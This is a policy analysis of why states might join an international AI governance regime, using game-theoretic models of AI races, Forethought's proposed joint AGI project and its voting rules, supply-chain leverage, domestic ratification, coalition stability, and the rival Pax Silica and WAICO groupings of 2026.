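A treaty might not be necessary. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and see each other do so. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold represents progress in safety research and institutions. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can develop AI. Whenever the better system is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

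Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and by 5% if both kept to the threshold. In the simplest version of the model, both firms do better by keeping to it once racing brings a chance of disaster above about 5% a year. But firms that would both gain from restraint may still fail to achieve it. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms only race at low risk and only hold back at high risk, while at intermediate risk either pattern can sustain itself. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour holding back. Secrecy makes holding back harder to sustain, because a firm that hides new abilities until it deploys them can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A regime between states could help just by requiring them to disclose what their laboratories have built but not yet released.

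### What access does to the race

So far the regime has offered restraint and no AI. Sharing AI as well could make the race calmer or fiercer.

Armstrong and colleagues list shared technology and joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. A state has less to fear from losing if it will receive part of the benefits whoever wins. If a regime guaranteed it 40% of the winner's gains, its enmity would fall from 1 to 0.6.

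But sharing technology also helps the follower catch up. When both sides know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level in this model is the gap in ability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If sharing halves both the gap and the enmity, safety stays the same. If it halves the enmity but cuts the gap to 0.2, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Sharing money, medicines or access through an interface should reduce enmity without closing the gap much, while sharing weights, chips and know-how closes it quickly. On this model, a regime meant to calm a race should therefore share the benefits of AI but be careful about sharing weights, chips and know-how.

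Whether a narrower gap is dangerous can depend on how hostile the rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise work by Stafford and others in which a narrower gap lowers the risk between bitter enemies but raises it between milder ones. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore start the race that the help was meant to prevent, unless the two are already so hostile that the laggard would use the technology even while behind. I don't know which case better describes the United States and China.

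Sharing chips would also make a pause harder to enforce. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so the leader has up to a year to notice cheating and respond. Computing power keeps growing while both are paused, which shortens the catch-up time. After about 19 months the agreement is no longer worth its monitoring costs, and after two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader from the start, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement that gave China chips in exchange for joining would therefore need much stricter inspections.

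A leader can also offer access in exchange for the laggard's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader far in front has little reason to share, and a laggard close behind would rather try to win. Unlike a state that closes its laboratories for cash, the laggard keeps learning, so it can start racing again if the leader breaks its word. A rival's withdrawal from the race is the nearest thing in these models to a reason for a frontier state to offer access. It is unclear whether the lag of 4 to 8 months between the two countries falls in the right range, because the range depends on stakes that nobody has measured.

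Generosity towards states that haven't joined weakens the case for joining. If the leading state shares its wealth with everyone, losing the AI race becomes less bad, and a trailing state that expects to live fairly well under the winner has less need of an agreement.

### Governments that see little danger

A government acts on the danger it believes in, which may be close to zero. With L at 0 and the same 80% and 20% chances of winning, the highest value of W at which each state joins is:

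| Chance of catastrophe | Leader | Follower | Limit if the follower makes concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 2 |
| 5% | 1.32 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 1.79 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 3.1 | 12.5 | 5 |

A follower that sees no danger still joins at any W up to 5, because it expects to lose the race. The leader joins only if winning is barely better than the agreement. Shared danger doesn't affect the leader's decision much unless it believes the danger is very serious.

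It is hard to establish how much danger governments see. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie argue that the figure for a race without coordination should be higher, since the survey answers allow for possible coordination and probably leave out wars over AI. That seems reasonable, but it is an argument about what governments should believe and doesn't show what they do believe.

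Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving in this direction. They point to the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and to the safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety tests with the government, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies supported slowing down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to make a slowdown possible. The people building these systems may now be more worried than the governments that would have to sign. The understandings those governments reached in 2026 required very little of either country.

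A government can also believe in the danger and still refuse to join, if it thinks that only its rival would be careless. It would then see little risk in winning the AI race and a large risk in losing it, and conclude that it had to win. Evidence that its own laboratories can lose control of a system would do more to change its mind than evidence that its rival's can.

### The danger an agreement leaves behind

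Aarne and Petrie's agreement is worth 1 because it avoids catastrophe altogether, which no real agreement could guarantee. If a 10% chance of catastrophe remains, as in Gan's example, its value drops to 0.9, and the leader's limit at d = 0.3 falls from 1.79 to 1.61. A state should therefore compare the danger of racing with the danger of a slower, supervised race, and this difference may be much smaller than d.

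Some of the remaining danger comes from systems that already exist. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause that begins above the safety threshold leaves both firms at risk until safety research catches up. An agreement can also create new danger. Aarne and Petrie warn that if the parties only monitor each other, they keep large stocks of chips that they could use for forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed, and the resulting race could be faster than the one they had avoided. Devices that physically enforce the rules would prevent this, but a state that bypassed them would have a bigger advantage over rivals whose chips were still restricted.

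The value of a pause also depends heavily on what happens when it ends. In Gan's deliberately grim scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. A 24-month joint pause reduces this to 7% if the danger ends for everyone as soon as one country completes the transition to the most advanced AI, but only to 79% if the other country carries on with its own, less careful programme.

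A leader might also get much of the benefit by pausing alone. In the same scenario, under the more hopeful assumption about how it ends, a 12-month joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 27%, while a pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29%. The follower's participation adds little during those 12 months because the follower needs that long to catch up. It becomes valuable when the leader wants to pause for longer than its lead will last.

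## Costs, supply chains, influence and domestic politics

Even a frontier state that doesn't need a regime's AI and isn't afraid of a race might join because of what other countries could offer or withhold. They could help it pay for computing power, lend it researchers and guarantee its supply of chips, or threaten to deny it all of these. Forethought makes this case in detail for its "Intelsat for AGI", the project with nine founding countries described earlier. Forethought shaped the plan to suit the United States, so if its inducements are too weak, a regime that required more of the United States would probably fail too.

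### What Washington would keep

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", plus four countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China and Taiwan could join later as ordinary members. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

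Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 operations. At the growth rate used earlier, the largest training runs would have reached that size in about 2026. Members would also have to let inspectors check that an approved model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries that stayed out and kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

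| Shareholder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10%, half of it in equal parts and half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23%, for sale in stages |

Votes are allocated according to equity, except that companies and individuals get no votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this allocation is meant to give other countries real influence over a few important decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

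A vote on the size of the next training run would need only a simple majority, because Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include it. With 52% of the vote, the United States would win even if every other member voted against it.

Suppose the United States wants to release a new model. Deployment is a major decision, as are choosing the company that builds the models, limiting the values that company may give them, and changing the treaty. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If every share carries a vote, the United States is 14.7 percentage points short of two-thirds of the votes. The other eight founders hold 15 points, so if they all agree, the decision passes by a third of a point. If one of them refuses, the United States has to find votes among the ordinary members.

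Many of the shares may carry no votes, however. This changes the result if the two-thirds threshold counts only the shares that do:

| Who votes | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All shareholders | 52% |
| Everyone except holders of the 23% for sale | 67.5% |
| Founders only | 77.6% |

The middle row applies if companies buy the whole 23%, or if nobody has bought it yet. In either case, the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes, and only the rule about founders restrains it. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that rule out, so under the draft the United States could make every major decision alone in either case.

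The omission matters a great deal to a country like Canada. Under the founders' rule, the United States needs five of the other eight to agree. If each of the remaining seven is as likely to agree as not, Canada's vote is decisive when exactly four of them agree, which happens 27% of the time. Without the rule, Canada's vote makes no difference once the United States has two-thirds.

Major decisions require a two-thirds vote, which the other members could never reach without American votes. The United States could therefore block any major decision, including one to enforce the treaty against it, though it could still fail to pass its own proposals.

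The United States would still give up a lot. At present, American companies decide when to release their models, and only their own government can stop them. In the project, five foreign governments would have to consent to a release. Half the computing power would be abroad, with the split weights and shutdown switches described earlier. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in its footnotes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the switches, and that its author has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all.

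### What the other founders could offer

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The countries in good standing would get their 10% of the equity free, so the investors who hold the other 90% would pay the full cost. Americans would pay 52/90 of it, or about $578 billion, which would be a large saving if the run stayed that size. But Forethought also wants the project to fund runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. At 3 times, Americans would pay $1.7 trillion, more than the whole cost of the smaller run, so the partners' money would make the project bigger without reducing what Americans spend.

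The United States can also raise money abroad without giving anyone a vote. Investing News Network's *Pax Silica* (2026) puts capital spending on AI at close to $750 billion a year, and much of that comes from public companies whose shares foreigners can buy. If Washington wanted other governments to contribute, it could copy the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how the United States stayed in charge of that programme while allies joined in three tiers, based on how much they paid, that determined how much technology they received and how early.

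Forethought thinks cost matters most if American leaders expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet. If they expected AI to improve itself at explosive speed, they would pay almost anything. The more modest expectation is more common, but it gives leaders less reason to take AI out of private hands.

Forethought argues that foreign scientists may become reluctant to help build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant, and that some of the best American researchers might refuse to work for a purely national project, especially under an unpopular president. An international project could reassure both groups. It might also persuade them to put up with strict security, which is a problem for any government project. Belfield says this security involves intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, a ban on personal devices, and work in cramped, windowless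 rooms.

The same security makes foreign talent harder to use, since many government facilities admit only citizens. For now, salaries and visas attract foreign researchers without a treaty. The order of June 2026, which barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from its newest models, also suggests that keeping foreign researchers is not Washington's top priority. Talent would become a stronger reason to join if many researchers began to leave.

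*Chips.* A treaty could give American buyers priority during a shortage, encourage chip manufacturers to expand, and stop members from supplying countries that refuse the rules. The United States is already pursuing much of this through Pax Silica, an AI supply chain coalition it launched in December 2025, and has not given the other members a vote on American AI in return. As of June 2026, the members included seven of Forethought's nine founders, all but Canada and New Zealand (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). According to Investing News Network, Japanese companies dominate the supply of light-sensitive chemicals that the most advanced chip-printing machines need, and South Korean companies make the fast memory for AI chips.

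Pax Silica's commitments are weak. Free Press Journal's *What Is Pax Silica?* (2026) describes the founding declaration as non-binding. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the November declaration treats protecting these supply chains as a shared task. Such a promise might not hold if two countries wanted the same scarce chips. But a company can also secure its place in the queue by paying early. Forethought's plan also has a gap, because Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, would not be a founder, though Washington has a separate economic security agreement with it.

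*Checks on power.* Forethought's other inducement is that foreign partners would make it harder for any one person or government to control AGI. American citizens might value this highly. But the treaty would restrain the president who signed it, so a president might be reluctant to sign unless they were more worried about a successor. Courts and Congress can check a president's power without a treaty, though a government that controlled AGI might be able to ignore them.

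Allied checks could also protect the United States from attack. Belfield points out that a rival has less reason to fear a surprise attack by a joint project, because one leader would find it hard to persuade several allies and companies in secret. The rival therefore has less reason to strike first. This reassurance depends on Washington giving up the power to act alone, which a supply contract would not require. It is unclear how far China would trust a veto held by eight of America's closest partners.

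### What they could threaten

An ally's threat can work only if carrying it out would hurt the United States more than joining would, and if the ally is willing to do so after Washington has refused.

Suppose joining would be a net loss of 3 for the United States after counting the inducements, and losing access to Dutch chip-making machines would be a loss of 10. The United States should join if it sees at least a 30% chance that the Netherlands will carry out its threat to stop sales. For the Netherlands, suppose stopping sales would be a loss of 8, including American retaliation, and having no say over AGI would be a loss of 10. If the United States refuses to join, the Netherlands should stop sales only if it sees at least an 80% chance that doing so will change Washington's mind. If it believes AGI is close and having no say would be a loss of 40, a 20% chance is enough. Forethought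 similarly argues that countries that fear losing all control over their future may do things that seem out of the question today.

Withholding equipment would do the most damage of all the threats, because no other company could quickly replace ASML's machines. But the most advanced American chips are made in Taiwan, so the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan as well, and ASML would lose some of its main customers. Japan and South Korea would find it even harder to act because, as Belfield notes, they rely on the United States for their defence against China. A threat to supply China instead would be still less believable from Japan, which would be strengthening the neighbour it most fears. Allies could more believably threaten smaller measures, such as slower deliveries or new conditions on servicing. They could start these quietly and reverse them later, but milder threats would also put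 less pressure on Washington.

The other founders could also close their markets to American AI. The European Union makes trade policy for all its members, so Germany and the Netherlands couldn't do this alone. A ban would deprive European companies of tools that their competitors use. It might still worry American companies that need foreign sales to pay for their data centres. A government that expected AGI to make exports unimportant would be much less worried.

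A rival programme, by contrast, would gain its builders something even if Washington ignored them. Forethought compares it to Airbus, which France, Germany, Spain and Britain created partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners, and which now has most of the market. Belfield imagines a joint laboratory with Dutch and East Asian equipment, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French or Scandinavian power. He reports that in 2024 the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years.

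That is at most €20 billion a year, a few per cent of what the industry now spends. Airbus also had decades to catch up. By Epoch AI's figures, a follower with a much smaller budget may be able to stay within several months of the frontier, so allies could probably build a useful model of their own. This would hurt the United States mainly by taking customers and researchers. Forethought suggests that the allies could also threaten to cut corners on safety or sell the model to China, but doing either would endanger them as much as the Americans.

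Forethought replies that the threats need not be very believable, because the United States would give up so little by joining. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If joining left the United States worse off by only 1 instead of 3, a 10% chance of losing the machines would be enough to justify it. But the United States gives up little only if the partners' votes and switches rarely constrain it, and the partners would be joining to get those votes and switches. Threatening to withhold equipment could plausibly win them a committee seat or guaranteed access to models, but much less plausibly a veto over when the United States deploys its best system.

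### Why a capable follower would say yes

The plan looks much better to countries such as Canada or South Korea. If the United States is going to build AGI anyway, a country that stays out could probably still buy access to the finished models, but it would have no say in what values they follow or when anyone uses them. Forethought warns that, at worst, such a country could lose all power over its own affairs.

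A country also gives up little by joining if its companies can't train models with more than 10^27 operations anyway. A country that hopes to do so soon would give up more, and Forethought's decision to limit the founders to nine matters a lot to it. France, for example, has strong AI companies but would not be a founder. It could buy shares, but its agreement would not count towards the six founders who must approve a major decision.

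The same fear weakens the followers' bargaining position. If they would rather have a small say than none, the United States can offer them very little. Belfield thinks it would more likely consult its partners and then decide alone, because voting would risk deadlock or an American defeat. The partners could still complain or withdraw their money and equipment, which would give them some influence without a formal vote, but they already have that kind of influence as suppliers.

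### The reward for building first

Forethought would give the founders' seats to trusted partners and to countries with power over the supply chain. To win the support of capable states, any regime will probably have to do something similar, which gives other states a reason to acquire capacity before the talks begin.

In a standard model of bargaining, each side gets its outside option (what it would have without a deal) plus half of the extra value the deal creates. Suppose a deal between the United States and a follower is worth 20 in total, and that without it the United States would have 10 and the follower 2. The deal adds 8, so the follower gets 2 + 4 = 6. If the follower first spends 1 on a laboratory that raises its outside option to 6, the deal adds only 4, and the follower gets 6 + 2 = 8. After paying for the laboratory it has 7, so it gains from building the laboratory even if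 it must close it when it joins.

In this model, a state gains from building a frontier project whenever the project costs less than half of what it adds to the state's outside option. If many states make the same calculation, the regime would at first increase the number of frontier projects, which it is meant to reduce. As an example, Forethought lists the threat that allies might buy as many chips as they can and promise to use them only in an international project. The United States also has an incentive to build. Forethought gives it 52% because it dominates AI, so a wider lead would help it ask for more.

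Negotiators could base each country's share on what it had at some past date, so that building now would gain it nothing. This works only if states believe that nobody will renegotiate the shares. Under Forethought's plan they would have good reason to doubt that, since the treaty is temporary. Capable followers that build laboratories now may have better reasons than gaining a larger share, such as fear of another suspension like the one in June 2026, but a regime that rewarded them for building would strengthen their motive.

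### Who has to agree at home

A government has to satisfy people at home as well as other governments, which the discussion so far has left out. Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each side's constituents accept or reject it, but can't change it without reopening the talks. Putnam quotes Robert Strauss, an American trade negotiator, who said he spent as much time bargaining with industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

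A country's win-set, in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements its constituents would accept. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Suppose the founders are bargaining over the American share of the votes, and the Senate would accept 50% or more while the other parliaments would accept up to 60%. Forethought's 52% would pass everywhere. If the security agencies then convinced enough senators to insist on at least 65%, no agreement could pass, however much the negotiators wanted one.

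A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. If each of the nine founders independently had a 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all nine would ratify would be only 39%. The true figure might be higher, because the smaller founders would find it hard to reject a treaty that the United States had accepted. A president could avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, but the partners would know that the next president could drop it more easily than a treaty.

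In the United States the plan would divide the groups whose support it needs:

| Group | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The company that wins the development contract | Much larger training runs | Ownership of the models it builds |
| Other frontier companies | A share of the profits, if they buy equity | The freedom to train frontier models |
| Chip companies | Very large advance orders | Customers in countries outside the rules |
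| Security agencies | Strict protection for the models | Sole control over secrets and data centres |
| The president | A majority on ordinary decisions | The power to deploy AGI alone |
| Congress | Another check on the president | The power to change AI rules without asking allies |

The companies are the hardest group to satisfy, because Washington would be promising something it doesn't own. The National reports that when the government pressed Anthropic to remove protections from its technology, the company refused. Belfield thinks buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars, and that seizing them would meet strong legal and political resistance. Technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main American stock index, so a treaty that destroyed their prospects in AI would also hurt many savers. The members would choose the contractor only after the project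 had begun, and until then every company would have to consider that it might lose the contract.

Security agencies would also resist, because a partner's citizens could be spies. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield would reassure the agencies by keeping the data centres in the United States under American guard. Forethought would put half of them abroad to protect the partners. Each arrangement removes the protection the other side wants most, so few agreements could win domestic approval on both sides.

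Ratification in Putnam's sense does not have to be democratic. In 1930 Japan's armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. China's army and Communist Party could similarly block a deal that Chinese diplomats had accepted.

An international agreement sometimes lets a government carry out a policy at home that it otherwise couldn't. Putnam noted that a clever move in either the international or the domestic negotiation can rearrange alliances in the other. An American government that wanted to slow the country's AI companies would face the objection that foreign competitors would overtake them. A treaty that bound those competitors would answer that objection. Some of the companies might then help get the treaty ratified, since in September 2026 the heads of several supported slowing down. The companies would have much less reason to support a joint project that took over their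 models.

The Trump administration would be a difficult partner for either. Jacob Helberg, the official behind Pax Silica, said in June that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", and a ban on private frontier training is a severe restriction. Forethought doesn't expect argument alone to change such views, and offers the plan for use after an event that suddenly changes the political mood.

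### Shares instead of access

Governments could avoid many of these obstacles by leaving AI in private companies and letting foreigners own part of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this option in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), though he is not very confident that it is the best one. One or more companies would build AGI under government safety rules and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. In one version, a single country could hold up to about 20%. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, and the company could reserve those shares for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. A state would then have a reason to join a regime even if it never used the company's models.

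This needs no international laboratory, no shared weights and perhaps no treaty. The companies keep their property, and the American government can still regulate and tax them. Bostrom also argues that it is less unequal than a national project. He puts the Gini index of global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. For a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, the index would be 0.96. The difference is small but in the direction he claims. Governments could also buy shares on behalf of citizens who can't afford them.

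Foreign shareholdings could also make a race less intense. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state that is sure of 20% of the winner's gains has an enmity of 0.8 instead of 1. This reduction is modest, and it assumes that the rival wants money more than control. China might own a fifth of an American company and still be unable to use its models, because the American government could forbid their export. Bostrom accepts that shares would not at present persuade America's rivals to give up their own programmes, though shares might make those programmes less urgent.

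Shareholders would also have to trust the host government. *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate, includes the objection that even the United States may be unable to credibly promise not to seize the company. Bostrom answers that investors still buy large amounts of American government debt, which suggests that they trust the government's financial promises. But a government saves only money by defaulting on its debt, whereas seizing the first AGI company might give it lasting dominance over everyone it cheated. Bostrom also suggests protections such as data centres in several countries and rich American investors who would defend their own property. Those investors would help more against an ordinary tax grab than in a national emergency.

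Other critics say that the model does too little about misuse or AI that escapes control, and doesn't lead towards a pause. Bostrom thinks governments could add rules for most of these problems, but agrees that a pause would need a different plan. The computer engineer Wei Dai objects that the model would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for increasing the danger to everyone. Bostrom prefers to leave that to moral criticism, and adds that governments could tax the companies more heavily.

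A simpler problem with using open investment to bring the United States into a regime is that foreigners can already buy shares in Alphabet, Nvidia and other American companies that depend on AI. Washington would receive little new money in return for promising never to nationalise these companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

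## Free-riding, exclusion and competing groups of states

A state that refuses to join an agreement can still benefit from what the members do. If nine countries stop training systems that might escape human control, a tenth is safer too, even if it signs nothing and keeps training them. Economists call the tenth country a free rider because it benefits without contributing. The more the members do, the safer outsiders already are, and the harder it is to persuade them to join.

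### Why large agreements fall apart

Economists studied a version of this problem in cartels. A company outside a cartel can benefit from the high price its members maintain without cutting its own output. Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues (1983), in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership*, called a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied the same test to treaties, which no court can force a state to join.

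Suppose ten identical states could each hold back from dangerous AI development. A state that holds back gives up 5 units of benefit and provides 2 units to every state, itself included. Holding back alone would leave a state with a net loss of 3, so none does it. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 × 2 − 5 = 15.

An agreement among all ten would still break up. With k members, each member gets 2k − 5 and each outsider gets 2k. Two members would get −1 each, so an agreement needs at least three. At three, each member gets 1, and nobody leaves because the other two would then abandon the agreement and everyone would get 0. In any larger agreement, a state gains 3 by leaving, because the others would carry on without it. For example, a member of a four-state agreement gets 3 but would get 6 if it left. An outsider would not join the three members either, since its payoff would drop from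 6 to 3. Only a coalition of three is stable, and it gives the ten states a combined 45 out of a possible 150. Each state would also rather be one of the seven outsiders, who get 6 each, than one of the members, who get 1.

Barrett found that a treaty can attract many members when there is little to gain from cooperation, but tends to achieve little when there is a lot to gain and many states are involved. The same is true in the example. If holding back gave every state 0.6 instead of 2, an agreement would need nine members to be worth having. All nine would stay because one departure would end it, but each would gain only 0.4.

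An AI system that escaped control in one country might harm all ten, however careful the other nine had been, so the danger from AI may not add up state by state the way carbon emissions do. Suppose restraint gives each state 20 if all ten hold back and nothing otherwise. A state that left would then see its net gain fall from 15 to 0, so the full agreement is stable because no state benefits from free-riding. But any one state can end the agreement by leaving, and might demand a concession to stay.

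### Access as a reward for members

Suppose that, with the original numbers, membership also brings access to AI, worth b to each member and unavailable to anyone else. A member of a large agreement then gets 2k − 5 + b, while one that leaves gets 2k − 2. If b is at least 3, all ten states stay. Access doesn't have to cover the full cost of restraint, because a state that leaves also loses the 2 it gained from its own restraint.

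A smaller access reward can produce a smaller stable coalition than no reward at all. Without access, the third state stays because its departure would end the agreement. With a reward of b = 1.5, the other two states would get 0.5 each from an agreement on their own, so they would keep it going. The third state would get 4 outside and only 2.5 inside, so it leaves. The stable coalition shrinks from three states to two, and the benefit to each outsider falls from 6 to 4.

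Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1997), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, developed the idea of tying environmental treaties to joint research, an approach political scientists call issue linkage. A country can enjoy cleaner air without signing a treaty, but it can't enjoy the results of joint research if the participants keep them to themselves. If countries have to accept the treaty to take part in the research, they can lose more by leaving than they would gain by free-riding.

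Linking joint research to restraint works only if the research gains are large enough and members can withhold them. Withholding AI models works for only a few months, until open-weight models catch up, but chips are easier to withhold. Members must also be willing to exclude others. If a partner values joint research with the United States at 4 and American restraint at only 2, it would rather keep the research than insist on the restraint.

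AI also differs from the environmental case because the reward, access to advanced AI, may give members more of the capability that the rules are meant to limit. Joint research on clean energy, by contrast, helps members comply by making it cheaper to cut emissions. Sharing medical or weather models would avoid this problem, but sharing general-purpose weights and chips would not.

### What happens when the suppliers leave

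Now suppose access is worth 4 to eight of the states and 0 to the other two, which already have frontier systems. If all ten are members, the eight get 19 each and the two frontier states get 15 each. Either frontier state could get 18 by leaving. If one leaves, the other can raise its payoff from 13 to 16 by leaving too.

The remaining eight would stay if they kept the access, since they would get 15 inside and 14 outside. But the frontier states supplied that access, and the best remaining models may be no better than free ones, as in the earlier calculation of lags. Suppose, then, that b falls to 0. Members now get 11 and could get 14 by leaving, so they leave one after another until only three remain, as would happen if nobody had offered access.

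This result assumes that each state expects the others to stay when it leaves. A frontier state that foresaw the collapse would stay, because it gets 15 inside the agreement and would get 6 once only three members were left. But foresight might not be enough to keep both suppliers in. If either can provide the access alone, each would prefer to leave and let the other keep the agreement going.

A model with ten identical states also fits AI poorly, because a few countries create most of the danger. Suppose instead that two of the ten are frontier states. A frontier state that restrains itself loses 10 and gives every state, itself included, 8, while any other state that does so loses 1 and gives every state 0.5. An agreement between the two frontier states would leave each with a net gain of 6. If one broke it, the other would be left with −2 and would stop restraining itself too, so the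 agreement is stable without any offer of access. Each of the other eight would lose a net 0.5 by joining, and a modest offer of access would make up for that.

On these numbers, access helps bring the other eight states into the regime but doesn't help the frontier states agree among themselves. The frontier states might willingly provide it, since each gains 4 if all eight others show restraint. But those eight matter less, and the frontier states would already have reached the more important agreement, with each other, for other reasons. If each frontier state stood to lose 17 instead of 10 from its own restraint, they would reach no agreement, and giving the other eight access wouldn't change that.

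### Penalties for staying out

A regime can also punish outsiders instead of rewarding members. In the ten-state example, a penalty of 3 on every outsider gives states the same incentive to join as access worth 3. Unlike access, a penalty can also influence states that have no use for the regime's models. The United States may be one such state, but American companies sell their products abroad, and a penalty could apply to those sales.

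William Nordhaus (2015) examined penalties of this kind for climate policy in *Climate Clubs*. Members of his club would meet a common target carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions and found that without penalties, no coalition that cut emissions by more than a little was stable. Modest tariffs could hold together a large club if the carbon price was also modest, but they became less effective as the carbon price rose.

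A trade penalty hurts more when more countries impose it. Suppose each member of the AI agreement imposes a penalty of 0.5 on every outsider:

| Members | What a member gets by staying | By leaving, without penalties | By leaving, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 15 | 18 | 13.5 |

A coalition of three is still stable, but so is one of all ten. Once a coalition has seven members, outsiders gain by joining, so it would grow by itself. A coalition of four would shrink back to three. The founders therefore have to bring in a large group at once, or agree that the rules will take effect only when enough states have ratified them.

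Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club. Its members must share something of public value, each must be better off after paying its dues, the club must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost, and no member should want to leave. AI safety meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how much danger a government sees, and a state with frontier AI might well think the dues are too high.

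The third condition is especially hard to meet. A small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, which makes Nordhaus's threat believable. But if Europe or a country elsewhere shut out American AI, it would hurt itself, and Washington could retaliate by withholding chips. Nordhaus also acknowledged that his tariffs would require changes to international trade law.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a trade penalty designed for AI. An international organisation would certify states whose domestic regulation of AI met a common standard. It would assess governments and leave them to supervise individual companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to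 export specialised chips to them. Belfield's later plan relies mainly on restricting chip exports.

The import ban could soon cover most of a country's exports, because companies might use language models to design shoes, write car software or schedule ships. Customs officers couldn't detect this by inspecting the goods, but under this proposal they would mainly need to know where the goods came from. The standard could also apply to many developers. As Scholefield and colleagues report, Trager's group suggested a threshold of 10^24 training operations, and GPT-4 used about 20 times that many in 2023. A wide ban puts more pressure on outsiders, but it also costs members more to maintain.

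Suppose the United States stays uncertified. Each of nine members would lose 1 by cutting off American exports and gain 2 if the United States exercised restraint. If the ban had more than a 50% chance of securing that restraint, all nine would gain on average by imposing it together. But each would gain more by quietly continuing to trade while the other eight imposed the ban, because its own absence would hardly reduce the pressure. A ban meant to solve the free-rider problem would therefore create another. Members could respond by penalising any state that ignored the ban, as long as enough were willing to enforce this second rule.

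Certification would be much more powerful if the United States were a member of the club. It could combine American chips with access to rich markets. A club founded by the United States could put pressure on China because China, a major exporter, would have something to lose. Middle powers would struggle to put pressure on either country through a club they founded.

### Two groups in 2026

In 2026 each frontier state was leading its own group. The United States led Pax Silica, a supply chain coalition, and China led the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). During the G7 summit in June, Wang Yi invited all countries to join WAICO.

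Pax Silica had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by its June summit, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, and Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO's founding agreement and lists 37 signatories, while EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) gives 38.

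| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan. Ten signed the declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates | 38 signatories, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa |
| Duties | A shared commitment to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, with no limits on AI development | Respect for broad principles, with no reported limits on AI development |
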